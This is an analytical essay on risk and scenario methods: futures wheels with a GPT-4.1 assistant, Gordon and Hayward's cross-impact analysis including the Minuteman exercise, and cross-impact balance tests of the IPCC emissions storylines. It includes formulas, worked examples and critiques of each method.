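The teams and the raters also answered different questions. At the third ring, a team asked what would follow if clubs had already lost members, so it was judging the 40%. Glenn even instructs the leader to have the group forget the item in the middle when it starts on the second ring. The raters judged whether the risk could arise from the chatbot, which is closer to the 14%. Pacinelli makes the same distinction in *The Futures Polygon*, where he writes that when a group calls an impact plausible, it means only that the impact is plausible if the main event happens,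 which does not imply a high probability.

Multiplication doesn't explain the whole pattern. The raters also scored probability directly on a scale of 1 to 7, and the scores for the chatbot risks fell only slightly, from 4.51 in the first ring to 4.48 in the second and 4.34 in the third. If the raters had been multiplying probabilities along the chain, the scores should have dropped much more steeply. The medical scores fell further, from 5.09 to 4.13, but the third ring there contained only six risks.

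The decline may have other causes. Teams reached the third ring last, when they may have been tired or short of ideas. A distant consequence can also look odd to someone who hasn't read the steps that led to it. The plausibility of the chatbot wheel's mitigations rose from 3.42 in the first ring to 3.86 in the third, so the outer ring was not worse in every respect.

A low plausibility score is also a poor reason to discard a consequence. In early 2025, many people might have given a low score to the idea that thumbs-up ratings would lead ChatGPT to encourage users' anger. If a risk is obvious to outsiders, the company has probably thought of it already. The wheel is meant for finding less obvious risks, some of which will turn out to be wrong.

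Pacinelli's remedy is to have participants estimate the probability that each impact on the finished wheel will occur by a given date. They usually do this over several anonymous rounds, in which they see the group's answers and reasons. The organiser then draws each impact as a spoke whose length is proportional to its probability and joins the ends to form a polygon. Short spokes show which impacts the group accepted as plausible but considers unlikely. Pacinelli concedes that it is very difficult to get people to give conditional probabilities that are consistent with each other.

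### What the AI assistant added

The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, and appeared in a sidebar next to the whiteboard. An early version posted an idea every few minutes, and participants called this intrusive and patronising. The final version responded only when asked. It could give a hint, propose or refine an idea, sort risks into groups, or find real incidents resembling a risk on the board.

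| | With assistant | Without | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: benefits | 68 | 29 | 134% |
| Chatbot: risks | 96 | 80 | 20% |
| Chatbot: mitigations | 78 | 54 | 44% |
| Chatbot: all | 242 | 163 | 48% |
| Medical: benefits | 33 | 27 | 22% |
| Medical: risks | 46 | 42 | 10% |
| Medical: mitigations | 59 | 29 | 103% |
| Medical: all | 138 | 98 | 41% |

Govers and colleagues report that teams with the assistant produced 48% more impacts for the chatbot and 22% more for the medical system. Their counts match the 48% figure, but the 22% figure matches only the increase in medical benefits. Across all medical impacts, the increase was 41%. Part of that difference is due to team size, since the medical teams with the assistant had 14 members in total and those without it had 11.

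For both systems, most of the extra ideas were benefits and mitigations. Someone deciding whether to release a chatbot would probably care most about the risks, which rose from 80 to 96 with the assistant. The chatbot risks were also rated more plausible with the assistant (3.86) than without it (3.56). For the kidney system, the assistant made no significant difference to the plausibility or severity of the risks, but it helped teams find more system-specific risks and more effective mitigations. A stronger model might have helped more with a specialised subject.

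Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the assistant. The researchers noticed that people proposed more systemic and longer-term risks, whereas the assistant's mostly concerned what the model itself might do wrong. They did not measure this difference, and it may reflect the assistant's instructions as much as the limits of GPT-4.1. The assistant was told to produce one specific, actionable risk in under ten words and to label it with one of six standard categories, which leaves little room for a chain of consequences.

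People who had used the assistant on the chatbot also felt less anxious, more in control and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend. The researchers count this as an improvement, but it could equally be a problem in a risk assessment, because the assistant had not made the chatbot any safer. One participant said the team became less critical of the assistant's suggestions under time pressure.

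Govers and colleagues advise teams to use AI sparingly at first and more later. Their participants preferred to work this way, but the experiment did not compare early use with late use. *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 148 teams of three designing a product. Some teams had a language model for 15 minutes while collecting ideas, and others had it for the same length of time while choosing and developing them. Experts rated the early users' proposals as clearly more creative. The late users did no better than teams without AI, partly because they went back to generating options when they had little time left to compare them.

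The two findings may be compatible because the tasks differ. A product team needs a few excellent ideas and should discard the rest, whereas an assessment team wants to miss as little as possible. Huang and colleagues found that even a small credit for each additional proposal put late users ahead of teams without AI.

A more serious worry is that people who ask the same model end up with the same ideas. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies and found that AI assistance made people's work more creative by 0.27 standard deviations but made their ideas less diverse by 0.86 standard deviations, though the second figure comes from only six comparisons. In one experiment in the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine ChatGPT users independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". AI can also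 displace people's own contributions. In *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough* (2025), a study with only 24 participants, groups with AI produced fewer human ideas than groups without it, and the quality did not change significantly.

Govers and colleagues found no loss of novelty or uniqueness, but they averaged scores for individual ideas. Ten companies could each produce a list with respectable scores and all overlook the same consequence. Such a shared omission would matter even more if language models replaced the expert panels entirely.

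Having people think of ideas before they use AI may reduce the problem. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), an experiment on writing metaphors, writers' ideas became more alike when AI supplied them but stayed diverse when AI only refined what people had already thought of. Prompting can help too. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) gave each session of a model the persona of a different ordinary person and told it to draft short titles, make them more distinct and then write out the ideas. Its ideas were more diverse than those of human participants. An assessment team could try the same prompts after finishing its own wheel, although Deng and colleagues used them to generate ideas for fitness products, not things that might go wrong.

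## The first cross-impact test, on the Minuteman missile

A futures wheel shows which consequences a group expects, but it can't be used to calculate how one consequence changes the chances of the others. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer had already tried to calculate this in 1966 with a card game. Two years later, Gordon and his co-author Hayward turned the game into a computer program and tested it on a decision whose outcome they knew, the American deployment of the Minuteman nuclear missile.

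### From a card game to a computer program

Helmer had helped develop the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds like those Pacinelli describes. Oxenfeldt (1973), in *Futurism*, describes a Delphi study in which Helmer and Gordon consulted 82 experts. One panel listed 49 inventions and breakthroughs and estimated when each would have an even chance of arriving. The panel dated each item separately, so its members did not have to consider whether early success with one would hasten or prevent another.

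Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away thousands of copies of the card game *Future* as promotional gifts. According to Gordon, each card described one possible event and its probability, which came largely from his and Helmer's judgement. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over and read how it changed the chances of other events, for example by raising the chance of event 12 by 10% and lowering that of event 53 by 15%. Players could also "invest" in an event to make it more likely, and the best investment was sometimes an event two or three steps away from the one they wanted.

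The first programs worked almost exactly like the game, except that a computer could play it a thousand times. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, sets out the 1968 procedure:

1. The analysts choose a set of events.
2. They estimate the probability that each event will happen by a certain date, and when it would happen.
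3. They take each pair of events, assume that the first one happens, and judge whether it makes the second more or less likely and how strongly. They also note whether one event has to come before the other.
4. The computer picks an event, normally at random, and draws a random number to decide whether it happens.
5. If the event happens, the computer adjusts the probabilities of all the events it has not yet decided. If the event does not happen, the 1968 program leaves them alone.
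6. The computer repeats steps 4 and 5 until it has decided every event. This completes one run and produces one scenario.
7. After 1,000 runs, the computer counts how often each event happened. An event that happened in 430 runs has a final probability of 43%.

The analysts then compare the final probabilities with the initial ones to see which events' probabilities rose or fell most because of the other events. To test a policy, they raise the initial probability of any event the policy would promote and run the program again.

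Later users tried to use fewer runs. Schindler cites a statistical study by Johnson, who concluded that the results were stable after about 50. That seems too few to detect small effects. For an event with a 30% probability, the standard error from random sampling alone is about 6.5 percentage points after 50 runs and 1.4 points after 1,000.

### The 1968 formula

When one event happens, the program changes the probability of another as follows:

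P′ = aP² + (1 − a)P, where a = kS(t − tₘ)/t

- P is the second event's probability before the adjustment, and P′ is its probability afterwards.
- S is the strength of the effect, from 0 (none) to 1 (the strongest possible).
- k is the direction: −1 if the first event makes the second more likely, +1 if it makes it less likely.
- t is the number of years from now to the date the forecast is for.
- tₘ is the number of years until the first event happens.

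Schindler prints the signs of k the other way round, but the formula only raises a probability when a is negative.

Oxenfeldt illustrates the method with a few developments that might occur by 1990. One is the end of crop damage from weather, with a probability of 30%, and another is limited weather control, which would make it more likely. Suppose the forecast looks 20 years ahead, weather control arrives in year 8, and its effect on crop damage has a strength of 0.8. Then

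a = −1 × 0.8 × (20 − 8)/20 = −0.48

P′ = −0.48 × 0.3² + 1.48 × 0.3 = 0.40

The probability that crop damage ends rises from 30% to 40%. If weather control arrived in year 18, it would have little time to take effect, and the probability would rise only to 32%.

Gordon and Hayward chose a quadratic formula partly because it leaves the probability of an impossible or certain event unchanged. They had no evidence that real events influence each other in this way. They said the assumption that direction, strength and time act linearly was hard to justify, and suggested trying other formulas.

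### The Minuteman exercise

Minuteman was a solid-fuelled missile that entered service in 1962. To reconstruct the decision to deploy it, Gordon and Hayward drew up a set of events from published literature, interviews with experts and their own opinions. They made all the estimates themselves and ran the matrix 1,000 times. Schindler describes this set-up but gives neither the list of events nor the final probabilities. Gordon leaves the exercise out of his 1994 history of the method.

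Even an impressive result would have been weak evidence, because Gordon and Hayward knew in 1968 that the United States had deployed the missile. People who know an outcome tend to remember the events that led to it and to think those events helped. Suppose an analyst starts deployment at 50% and lists three events that favoured it, each with a strength of 0.5 and halfway through the period. If all three happen, the formula raises the probability to 56%, then 62%, then 68%. It would do the same if the events had made no difference but the analyst believed they had. Someone forecasting in 1957 would also have had to consider things that might have stopped the missile but didn't, such as a run of failed tests or a cheaper rival.

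A single outcome also cannot show whether a probability was right. The deployment would be consistent with a forecast of 70% from the program, but also with one of 40%, since events with a 40% chance happen quite often.

Gordon and Hayward's other exercise was a real forecast, about the future of transport. Of the modes of transport they considered, fast underground trains rose most in probability once they accounted for the other events. They took this as a sign that changing customer preferences, social customs and technology might favour such trains. However, even a large rise, such as from 5% to 15%, would still leave the trains unlikely.

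### How far the results depend on the adjustment rule

The forecaster Selwyn Enzer objected that the quadratic formula limits how much one event can affect another. For an event with probability P, the largest possible change is P(1 − P), which is 25 percentage points at 50% but less than 2 points at 2%. An event at 20% can rise to 36% at most. The formula therefore cannot represent a breakthrough that turns a remote possibility into a likely one.

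Enzer used odds in his later work, and Gordon's 1994 description of the method does the same. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 25% means odds of 0.25/0.75, or one to three. Experts estimate the new probability of event B if event A happens, instead of rating the strength of the impact on a scale as before. The program converts B's original and new probabilities into odds, then divides the new odds by the original odds to get a multiplier.

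Gordon gives an example about the chemical industry. Companies have a 25% chance of moving much of their research onto computers by 2000, but a 50% chance if the returns on conventional research decline. The odds go from one to three to one to one, so the multiplier is 3. Now suppose that government intervention has already raised the 25% to 35%. If returns then decline, the program multiplies the current odds by 3:

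0.35/0.65 × 3 = 1.62, which is a probability of 1.62/2.62 = 62%

Enzer's version removes the low ceiling on how far one event can raise another's probability. An event that multiplies the odds of another by 20 can raise its probability from 20% to 83%. But the method still assumes that a multiplier of 3 stays at 3 whatever else has happened, and nobody asked the experts about that. Oxenfeldt called the assumption that two factors always interact in the same way "highly dubious".

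The order in which the program decides events matters too. In one test, Gordon set an increase in government intervention in innovation as certain. The table compares the judgements he had entered with the results of the run.

| Event | Initial probability | Judged probability if intervention increases | Result of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of plastics expands sixfold | 15% | 10% | 13% |
| Chemical research moves to computers | 25% | 35% | 30% |
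| Chemical industry expands into textiles | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| Returns on conventional research decline | 20% | 40% | 29% |

Every result is about halfway between the first two figures, probably because the program decides events in random order. In half of the runs it decides the other event before the intervention, so the intervention cannot affect it. Someone who read only the last column would conclude that intervention raises the chance of declining returns by 9 points, although the input judgement was 20 points. A team that wants to know what follows from releasing an AI model should therefore have the program decide the release first in every run. The 1968 program could do this for events that the analysts had marked as necessary predecessors.

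### Counting the same influence twice

An expert who puts the chance of ending crop damage at 30% may already have allowed for the possibility of weather control. If the program then raises her estimate whenever weather control happens, it counts that influence twice.

The 1968 program made this worse by doing nothing when an event failed to happen. Suppose weather control has a 20% chance, always comes first, and raises the probability that crop damage ends from 30% to 40%. Across all the runs, crop damage ends with a probability of

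0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.32

The expert's estimate of 30% already allowed for the possibility of weather control. To keep her average at 30%, the program would have to lower the probability to 27.5% in the runs without weather control. An error of 2.5 points may not matter, but the errors add up when a dozen events each raise the probability.

Enzer's later version removes the bias by adjusting for events that do not happen. An alternative is to tell the experts to judge each event as if none of the others had happened. This can be hard, because few people have a clear idea of how likely a new weapon would be if none of the related technologies existed.

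If the experts judge each event in isolation, the final probabilities are new forecasts. If they already have the other events in mind, Gordon expects the final probabilities to be close to the initial ones, and treats any difference as a sign of inconsistent judgements or of effects involving more than two events. The program then serves mainly to check the judgements for coherence and to try out policies.

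### Estimates that break the rules of probability

The 1968 program had no check of this kind. Schindler cites Mitchell and Tydeman, who pointed out that the procedure did not require the estimates for a pair of events to obey the laws of probability. Enzer added a rule that repairs impossible estimates automatically. In the earlier example of the job-application assistant, the team's three estimates imply a −30% probability that employers stop reading letters if the assistant does not catch on. Enzer's rule would set that figure to zero and lower the probability for the case where the assistant does catch on from 70% to 50%. The repair is quick, but the team never discusses which estimate was wrong.

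Estimates can also pass Gordon's limits and still contradict each other. In his chemical example, declining returns raise the chance of computer-based research from 25% to 50%, while computer-based research lowers the chance of declining returns from 20% to 5%. Each figure is within its limits. But there are two ways to calculate the probability that both events happen:

- From declining returns: 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%
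- From computer-based research: 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25%

They should give the same answer, because in probability theory, if A makes B more likely, then B must make A more likely.

Yet the two judgements are reasonable. Companies might turn to computers because laboratory work pays less, and the computers might then spare them the least profitable experiments. The judgements make sense as statements about what happens to B if A comes first. Schindler notes that some researchers read cross-impacts this way, and that the classical rules then have only limited application. Analysts therefore have to decide which question they are asking. Judgements about what happens first let them describe a development that undermines its own cause, but they give up most of the arithmetic checks that reveal contradictions between ordinary conditional probabilities.

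### Effects that take three events

A cross-impact matrix has a cell for every pair of events but none for combinations of three. For example, a nuclear waste store might have three barriers: a metal canister, a layer of clay and the surrounding rock. If each barrier has a 10% chance of failing, rising to 20% when a given other barrier has failed, the chance that the canister and the clay both fail is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Calculating the chance that all three fail also requires an estimate of how likely the rock is to fail once both of the others have, which the matrix doesn't contain.

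Enzer's odds method still gives an estimate of the chance that all three barriers fail. If one barrier's failure raises the rock's chance of failing from 10% to 20%, it multiplies the rock's odds of failing by 2.25. When both other barriers have failed, the program multiplies the odds by 2.25 twice, which gives the rock a 36% chance of failing. The other two barriers have a 2% chance of both failing, so the probability that all three fail is 0.02 × 0.36, or 0.72%. If a single earthquake would break all three, the true probability could be as high as 2%.

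Gordon acknowledges that important interactions may involve three or more events, but warns that asking about them would greatly increase the work. With ten events, asking how every pair affects every other event would add 360 judgements to the original 90.

Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, offer a way to leave such questions open. Risk assessors usually want an estimate that may be higher than the actual risk but not lower, so Salo and colleagues object to variants of cross-impact analysis that do not use probabilities, including cross-impact balance. Their own method treats the experts' statements as constraints on the probabilities of all possible scenarios. It helps the experts keep their statements consistent, then uses mathematical optimisation to find the lowest and highest overall risk that the statements allow.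 They illustrate it with nuclear waste repositories.

For the three invented barriers, the risk could be anywhere from zero to 2%. A cautious regulator would plan for 2%, almost three times the figure from the odds method. If the range is too wide to be useful, the regulator can next ask the experts how the rock would behave after the other two barriers had failed.

This handles three-way effects better than multiplying odds, because it doesn't treat an assumption as an expert judgement. It still depends on the experts' estimates. If each barrier really has a 30% chance of failing, the upper limit of 2% could be far too low. The calculation also becomes harder with each added event, because the number of scenarios doubles. Ten yes-or-no events produce 1,024 scenarios, and 40 produce more than a trillion.

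### The work involved

At two minutes per judgement, a ten-event matrix takes three hours and a 40-event matrix takes 52 hours. Gordon writes that with the larger matrix "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high." Tired experts probably give worse answers, so adding events to cover more ground may lower the quality of every judgement.

Enzer asked his experts to rate the importance of each event and kept only the most important. This shortens the work, but it relies on the experts to know which events matter before they have considered how the events interact. An event that seems minor by itself may have its main effect through others. Computers have made the runs almost effortless, but they haven't made the judgements much easier to collect. In *Asiantuntija-arvioiden määrittäminen todennäköisyyspohjaiseen ristivaikutusarviointiin*, a Finnish bachelor's thesis on obtaining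 such judgements from experts, Lyly (2020) expects the process to take much more time and effort in larger studies and to be difficult to run remotely.

### Has anyone checked the forecasts?

There seems to be no study that scores cross-impact forecasts against what later happened. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), Koessler and Schuett report that they found theoretical arguments for the method's accuracy but no empirical studies. The main arguments are that consistent forecasts may be more accurate, and that forecasters may do better if they have to consider how events affect each other. Gordon had already called it "unproved" in 1994 that conditional estimates are more accurate than direct ones. Koessler and Schuett still encourage AI companies to use the method before particularly important decisions, such as deploying a new model.

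Old studies could provide the data. Gordon mentions one from 1974 on events that might affect air traffic in Paris up to 1990, one from 1977 on nuclear power, and a 1990 experiment on the European car industry towards 2000. Those dates have passed, so anyone who has the original estimates could score them with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If an event goes from 20% before the runs to 29% afterwards and then happens, its score improves from 0.64 to 0.50. If it does not happen, its score worsens from 0.04 to 0.08. Averaging the scores over a few hundred events would show whether the final probabilities were better than the experts' initial ones. If they weren't, the matrix would not have improved accuracy, even if it had made the forecasts more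 coherent.

The record may be missing partly because the method's early users did not want that kind of test. Oxenfeldt reports that futurists rejected accuracy as a standard for their work, because one of their aims was to warn people about bad developments in time to prevent them. This objection has some merit, because if a company forecasts that its chatbot will make users dependent and then redesigns it, the harm may never occur and the forecast will look wrong. But the company could keep separate forecasts for the original and redesigned chatbots, and score the ones for the version it released. It could also score its forecasts for events in its matrix that it has little power over, such as a competitor's next release.

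## Consistency scoring of the UN climate panel's emissions scenarios

Gordon's cross-impact programs require numerical probabilities, which experts can rarely give with confidence for something like the world's energy supply in 2100. Critics also objected that expert opinion was too rough to support elaborate calculations. In 2001 Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balance (CIB), which uses scores instead of probabilities. Other researchers later used CIB to check the emissions scenarios of the UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

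### How CIB scores a scenario

In CIB, a scenario consists of one state for each descriptor, or factor. Analysts score how each state affects each state of the other descriptors, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no direct effect.

An invented example has two descriptors. Climate policy is either strict or lax, and the main source of energy is either coal or clean.

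| If this holds | Coal | Clean energy | Strict policy | Lax policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict policy | −3 | +3 | | |
| Lax policy | +2 | −2 | | |
| Coal | | | −2 | +2 |
| Clean energy | | | +1 | −1 |

The third row assumes that a large coal industry lobbies against strict policy. The scores in each row add up to zero. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) recommends this because anything that promotes one state should hinder its alternatives.

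To test a scenario, the analysts add up the scores that each state of a descriptor receives from the other descriptors. These totals are the descriptor's impact balance. A scenario is consistent if every descriptor is in the state with the highest total, or tied for it. In symbols:

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), for every descriptor j and every state l of j

Here zᵢ is the state of descriptor i in the scenario, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) is the score for that state's effect on state l of descriptor j. The left side is the total for the state that the scenario assumes, and the right side is the total for an alternative. The example has four possible scenarios:

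| Scenario | Totals for coal / clean | Totals for strict / lax | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict policy, clean energy | −3 / +3 | +1 / −1 | Yes |
| Lax policy, coal | +2 / −2 | −2 / +2 | Yes |
| Strict policy, coal | −3 / +3 | −2 / +2 | No |
| Lax policy, clean energy | +2 / −2 | +1 / −1 | No |

Nobody needs a computer for four scenarios, but ten descriptors with three states each have 59,049. Most studies use between 10 and 20 descriptors.

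With more than two descriptors, one descriptor can be subject to opposing influences. Weimer-Jehle illustrates this with five acquaintances who can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. Tom thinks highly of Helen, so her agreement adds 3 to the score for his agreeing. He listens somewhat less to Max, whose disagreement subtracts 2 from it. If Helen agrees and Max disagrees, the total for Tom's agreeing is +1, so a scenario in which he is indifferent is inconsistent.

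Only two of the group's 243 possible scenarios are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly. Someone who saw only the outcomes might wrongly conclude that one had persuaded the other.

### Updating an inconsistent scenario

Analysts can also start from an inconsistent scenario and repeatedly correct it, a procedure called succession. Under the usual rule, they move every descriptor that is in the wrong state to its highest-scoring state at once. This changes the influences on other descriptors, so the analysts recalculate the balances. Weimer-Jehle starts one succession with Tom indifferent, Nancy and Max disagreeing, and Ray and Helen agreeing. After five updates, the succession reaches the consistent scenario in which only Nancy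 and Max agree.

Some successions never settle. In the energy example, strict policy with coal has both descriptors in the wrong state. Changing both gives lax policy with clean energy, and changing both again leads back to the start. This cycle occurs because the rule changes both descriptors at once. If the analysts change only the descriptor furthest from its best state, strict policy with coal becomes strict policy with clean energy and stays there. The choice of rule never affects which scenarios are consistent, but it can affect where the inconsistent ones end up.

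A cycle can also come from the judgements themselves. Suppose that smoke from coal makes voters demand strict policy, and that clean air makes them lose interest in it. Strict policy then leads to clean energy and clean air, clean air to lax policy, lax policy to coal, and coal back to strict policy. None of the four scenarios is consistent, and the updates repeat this cycle under either rule. If the world behaved like this, a search for stable futures would find none, and the cycle would be the useful result.

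### The panel's storylines

The IPCC published its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* in 2000. It built the scenarios around four storylines, short descriptions of how the world might develop during the century:

- A1: economies grow fast and the world's regions become more alike. This storyline has three groups of scenarios, which rely on fossil fuels (A1FI), on other energy sources (A1T) or on a balance of both (A1B).
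- A2: regions concentrate on their own affairs, population keeps rising, and income and technology advance more slowly.
- B1: regions become more alike, as in A1, but move towards services and cleaner technology.
- B2: people look for local solutions, with moderate growth.

IPCC documentation shows that six modelling teams turned the storylines into 40 numerical scenarios, mostly keeping to common targets for population and economic growth. Climate researchers then used the resulting emissions to estimate future warming. Governments partly decided the final selection. At a meeting in Kathmandu in March 2000, they approved a summary that added two illustrative scenarios, from the A1FI and A1T groups, to the one already chosen for each storyline.

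The storylines were also supposed to keep the assumptions consistent. The panel wrote, for example, that rapid technological change would hardly fit with low labour productivity and stagnant incomes. The writers checked such combinations by discussion and judgement, which is manageable for a few factors but becomes hard when each of ten factors affects several others.

If the storylines leave out a combination of factors, the omission can affect a great deal of later work, and better climate physics will not correct it. *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal* (2017) explains that each generation of climate scenarios has taken its long-term outlook for coal, oil and gas from large computer models, and that the resulting range influences all studies of climate change.

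### Which scenarios passed

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, tested the panel's storylines with CIB. Vanessa Schweizer had done an earlier version for her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. She wanted to reduce overconfidence, a long-standing problem in energy forecasting, by breaking each storyline into smaller judgements and recombining them. Kosow (2015) explains in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios* that the researchers reconstructed the published storylines and analysed their assumptions about how the factors affected each other. They could then ask how the panel's selection would have looked if the panel had used CIB from the start.

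The four storylines differed widely in consistency. The researchers also found that the panel had under-represented futures in which development depends heavily on carbon. According to Kosow, several fully consistent scenarios were missing from the published set.

Schweizer gives more detail about the earlier version in her *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*. The carbon-intensive futures were fully consistent and stayed consistent when she changed individual judgements. Some might have had higher emissions than any the panel discussed. The low-emission A1T scenarios were more sensitive to such changes, and became much more consistent when she strengthened the assumed influence of global environmental policy on energy systems.

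Schweizer interpreted the consistent scenarios as describing trends that reinforce themselves, and the others as describing unstable or transitional conditions that were still possible. In the energy example, a country that passes a strict climate law will keep burning coal for years in its old power stations. A scenario that combines strict policy with coal is realistic for those years but is a poor description of the next half-century. She concluded that the panel's scenarios were not equally plausible as descriptions of long-term trends, although the panel had presented them as if they were.

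The panel's instructions may partly explain the result for A1T. Governments had asked for scenarios without new climate policies, so the writers needed other reasons for a fast-growing world to give up fossil fuels. Schweizer recommended that future scenarios explicitly include energy and emissions policies. Including them could also affect the carbon-intensive futures, which are easier to sustain in a scenario if no government responds to the warming they cause.

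### What later emissions can show

Schweizer noted in 2010 that global emissions had been tracking the highest rates the IPCC had considered, and suggested that her study had anticipated this. But the papers she cites for this observation date from 2006 to 2008, before she finished her dissertation in May 2010. Her finding was therefore not a forecast, and hindsight could have affected her analysis, as it did the Minuteman exercise. Growth in fossil-fuel emissions then slowed, from about 3% a year in the 2000s to about 1% a year in the 2010s.

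Neither decade's emissions show whether the panel left out an important future. The published set already contained the fossil-intensive A1FI group, so emissions near the top of the range don't show that anything was missing. Slower growth doesn't refute the finding either, because CIB didn't assign a probability to a carbon-intensive future. Governments may also have avoided such a future partly because scientists warned them about it.

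Total emissions are also a poor test because different scenarios can produce the same total. Emissions can double because incomes double while the fuels stay the same, or because the energy supply becomes twice as carbon-intensive while incomes stay the same. A more informative test would examine the individual judgements, for example whether countries with large coal industries adopted weaker climate policies than otherwise similar countries. If they did not, the analysts would have to change the matrix, whatever had happened to emissions.

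Climate modellers now compare scenarios with the historical record as a separate check. The IAM Consortium, a network of modelling groups, publishes criteria that flag scenarios whose coal production does not match historical values. On at least one of its measures, a scenario fails if it is more than 20% off in 2010, 2015, 2020 or 2025. A scenario could pass this test and still combine incompatible assumptions about 2080, or have consistent assumptions but start from the wrong amount of coal.

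### Whether other people can follow the reasoning

Readers who disagree with a written storyline often cannot tell which assumption to dispute. With CIB, they can look up a score, change it and rerun the calculation. Lloyd and Schweizer (2014), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and argue that CIB is more objective than the traditional methods. Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, report that Lloyd and Schweizer also consider CIB easier to trace, reproduce and revise.

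This is a philosophical argument rather than an experiment. The scenarios are reproducible in the sense that anyone who runs the same matrix will get the same consistent ones, which a discussion group can't guarantee. But they may not be reproducible across groups of experts, who might fill in the matrix differently. To find out how much that matters, researchers would have to give the same descriptors to several groups working separately and compare their scenarios.

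Kosow studied how well people could follow the method in two projects that combined CIB with computer models, one on environmental conditions in Germany in 2030 and the other on Lima's water supply up to 2040. She conducted 32 interviews, observed the work and analysed the documents. She then rated how traceable each part was, from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high).

| What people tried to trace | Who | Germany | Lima |
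|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed future of each factor | Everyone | 5 | 5 |
| Assumed effects between factors | Outsiders or non-experts | 2 | 2 |
| Assumed effects between factors | Method experts on the project | 6 | 6 |
| How each scenario came together | Outsiders or non-experts | 3 | 3 |
| How each scenario came together | Method experts on the project | 6 | 6 |
| Why the team chose this set of scenarios | Experts only | 3 | 1 |

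Outsiders could see what a scenario assumed about population, for example, but not how population was supposed to affect anything else. Those effects are the main thing CIB adds. They were hard to see partly because the teams turned the results into stories and model inputs, which hid the connections again. Even members of the groups that built the scenarios gained only a rough understanding of the calculation. A team that wants outside criticism would have to publish the matrix and the reason for each score.

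Kosow also rated the consistency of the scenarios themselves, giving them 6 out of 6 in the German project and 5 in the Lima project. This is weaker evidence than it seems. She used CIB's own definition of consistency, and CIB keeps only scenarios that meet it, so a team that applies the method correctly is bound to score well. The Lima project lost a point because its members had changed one of the four scenarios at the end to keep the group's support. Neither project had a comparison group working without CIB.

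The evidence that CIB finds overlooked futures does not have this problem. Besides the climate study, Weimer-Jehle and colleagues cite two comparisons in which CIB produced scenarios that intuitive methods had missed. They also report that by 2020 Schweizer was among the researchers who thought CIB could limit wishful thinking. Weimer-Jehle invented the method and so has an interest in its success, but the review devotes seven sections to its difficulties.

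### Adding up rankings

When experts score one effect as 3 and another as 2, they may mean only that the first is stronger. CIB adds the scores as if they measured amounts. If two moderate influences (+2 each) favour more coal use and one strong influence (−3) opposes it, the total is +1 and coal use grows. If the experts had used 5 instead of 3 for a strong influence, the total would be −1 and coal use would shrink, although every effect would still have the same rank.

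Weimer-Jehle allows scores of any size and even scores that are not numbers, provided there is a meaningful way to add and compare them. The experts therefore have to agree that two weak influences balance one moderate influence. If they do not agree, the analysts can rerun the matrix with several scales and trust only the scenarios that remain consistent in all of them.

Results can also depend on very few cells. In the energy example, changing the effect of coal on policy from −2 and +2 to +2 and −2 makes the coal future inconsistent and leaves strict policy with clean energy as the only stable outcome. Which version is right depends on whether coal companies or angry voters have more influence on governments, and reasonable experts could disagree about that. Schweizer's tests are reassuring for the carbon-intensive futures but less so for A1T.

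In *Telling better stories* (2012), a comment on the climate study, Eric Kemp-Benedict of the Stockholm Environment Institute supported using CIB for the next set of climate scenarios. But Weimer-Jehle and colleagues quote his warning that the experts' worldviews influence the results and that the formal method can hide this. A group may also record the view of its majority or its most powerful members as if everyone agreed. To see whether a disagreement affects the outcome, some analysts run a separate matrix for each opposing camp.

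In CIB, ten descriptors with three states each need 810 scores, compared with 90 for ten events in Gordon's method. At two minutes each, the 810 scores would take 27 hours, although experts can skip many pairs that have no direct connection. Kosow (2016), in *The best of both worlds*, warns that teams that try to reduce this effort risk various types of bias. Like Gordon's matrix, CIB works with pairs, so three-way effects are hard to include.

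### Consistent does not mean likely

Both consistent scenarios in the energy example pass the same test, and a government cannot use the matrix to determine which one to expect. The number of starting points that lead to each cannot be a probability, because it depends on the rule for changing descriptors. When the analysts change only the worst descriptor, two of the four scenarios end at each consistent one, which could suggest a 50% chance for each. Under the usual rule, each consistent scenario is reached only from itself, and the other two scenarios cycle forever.

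This is why Salo and colleagues object to using methods like CIB for risk assessment. A catastrophe with a 1% chance and one with a 30% chance may be equally consistent, but they require different precautions. *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* (Roponen and Salo, 2023) offers an alternative that assigns probabilities to scenarios. Schweizer herself saw CIB as a first step towards probabilities and suggested combining it with Bayesian networks.

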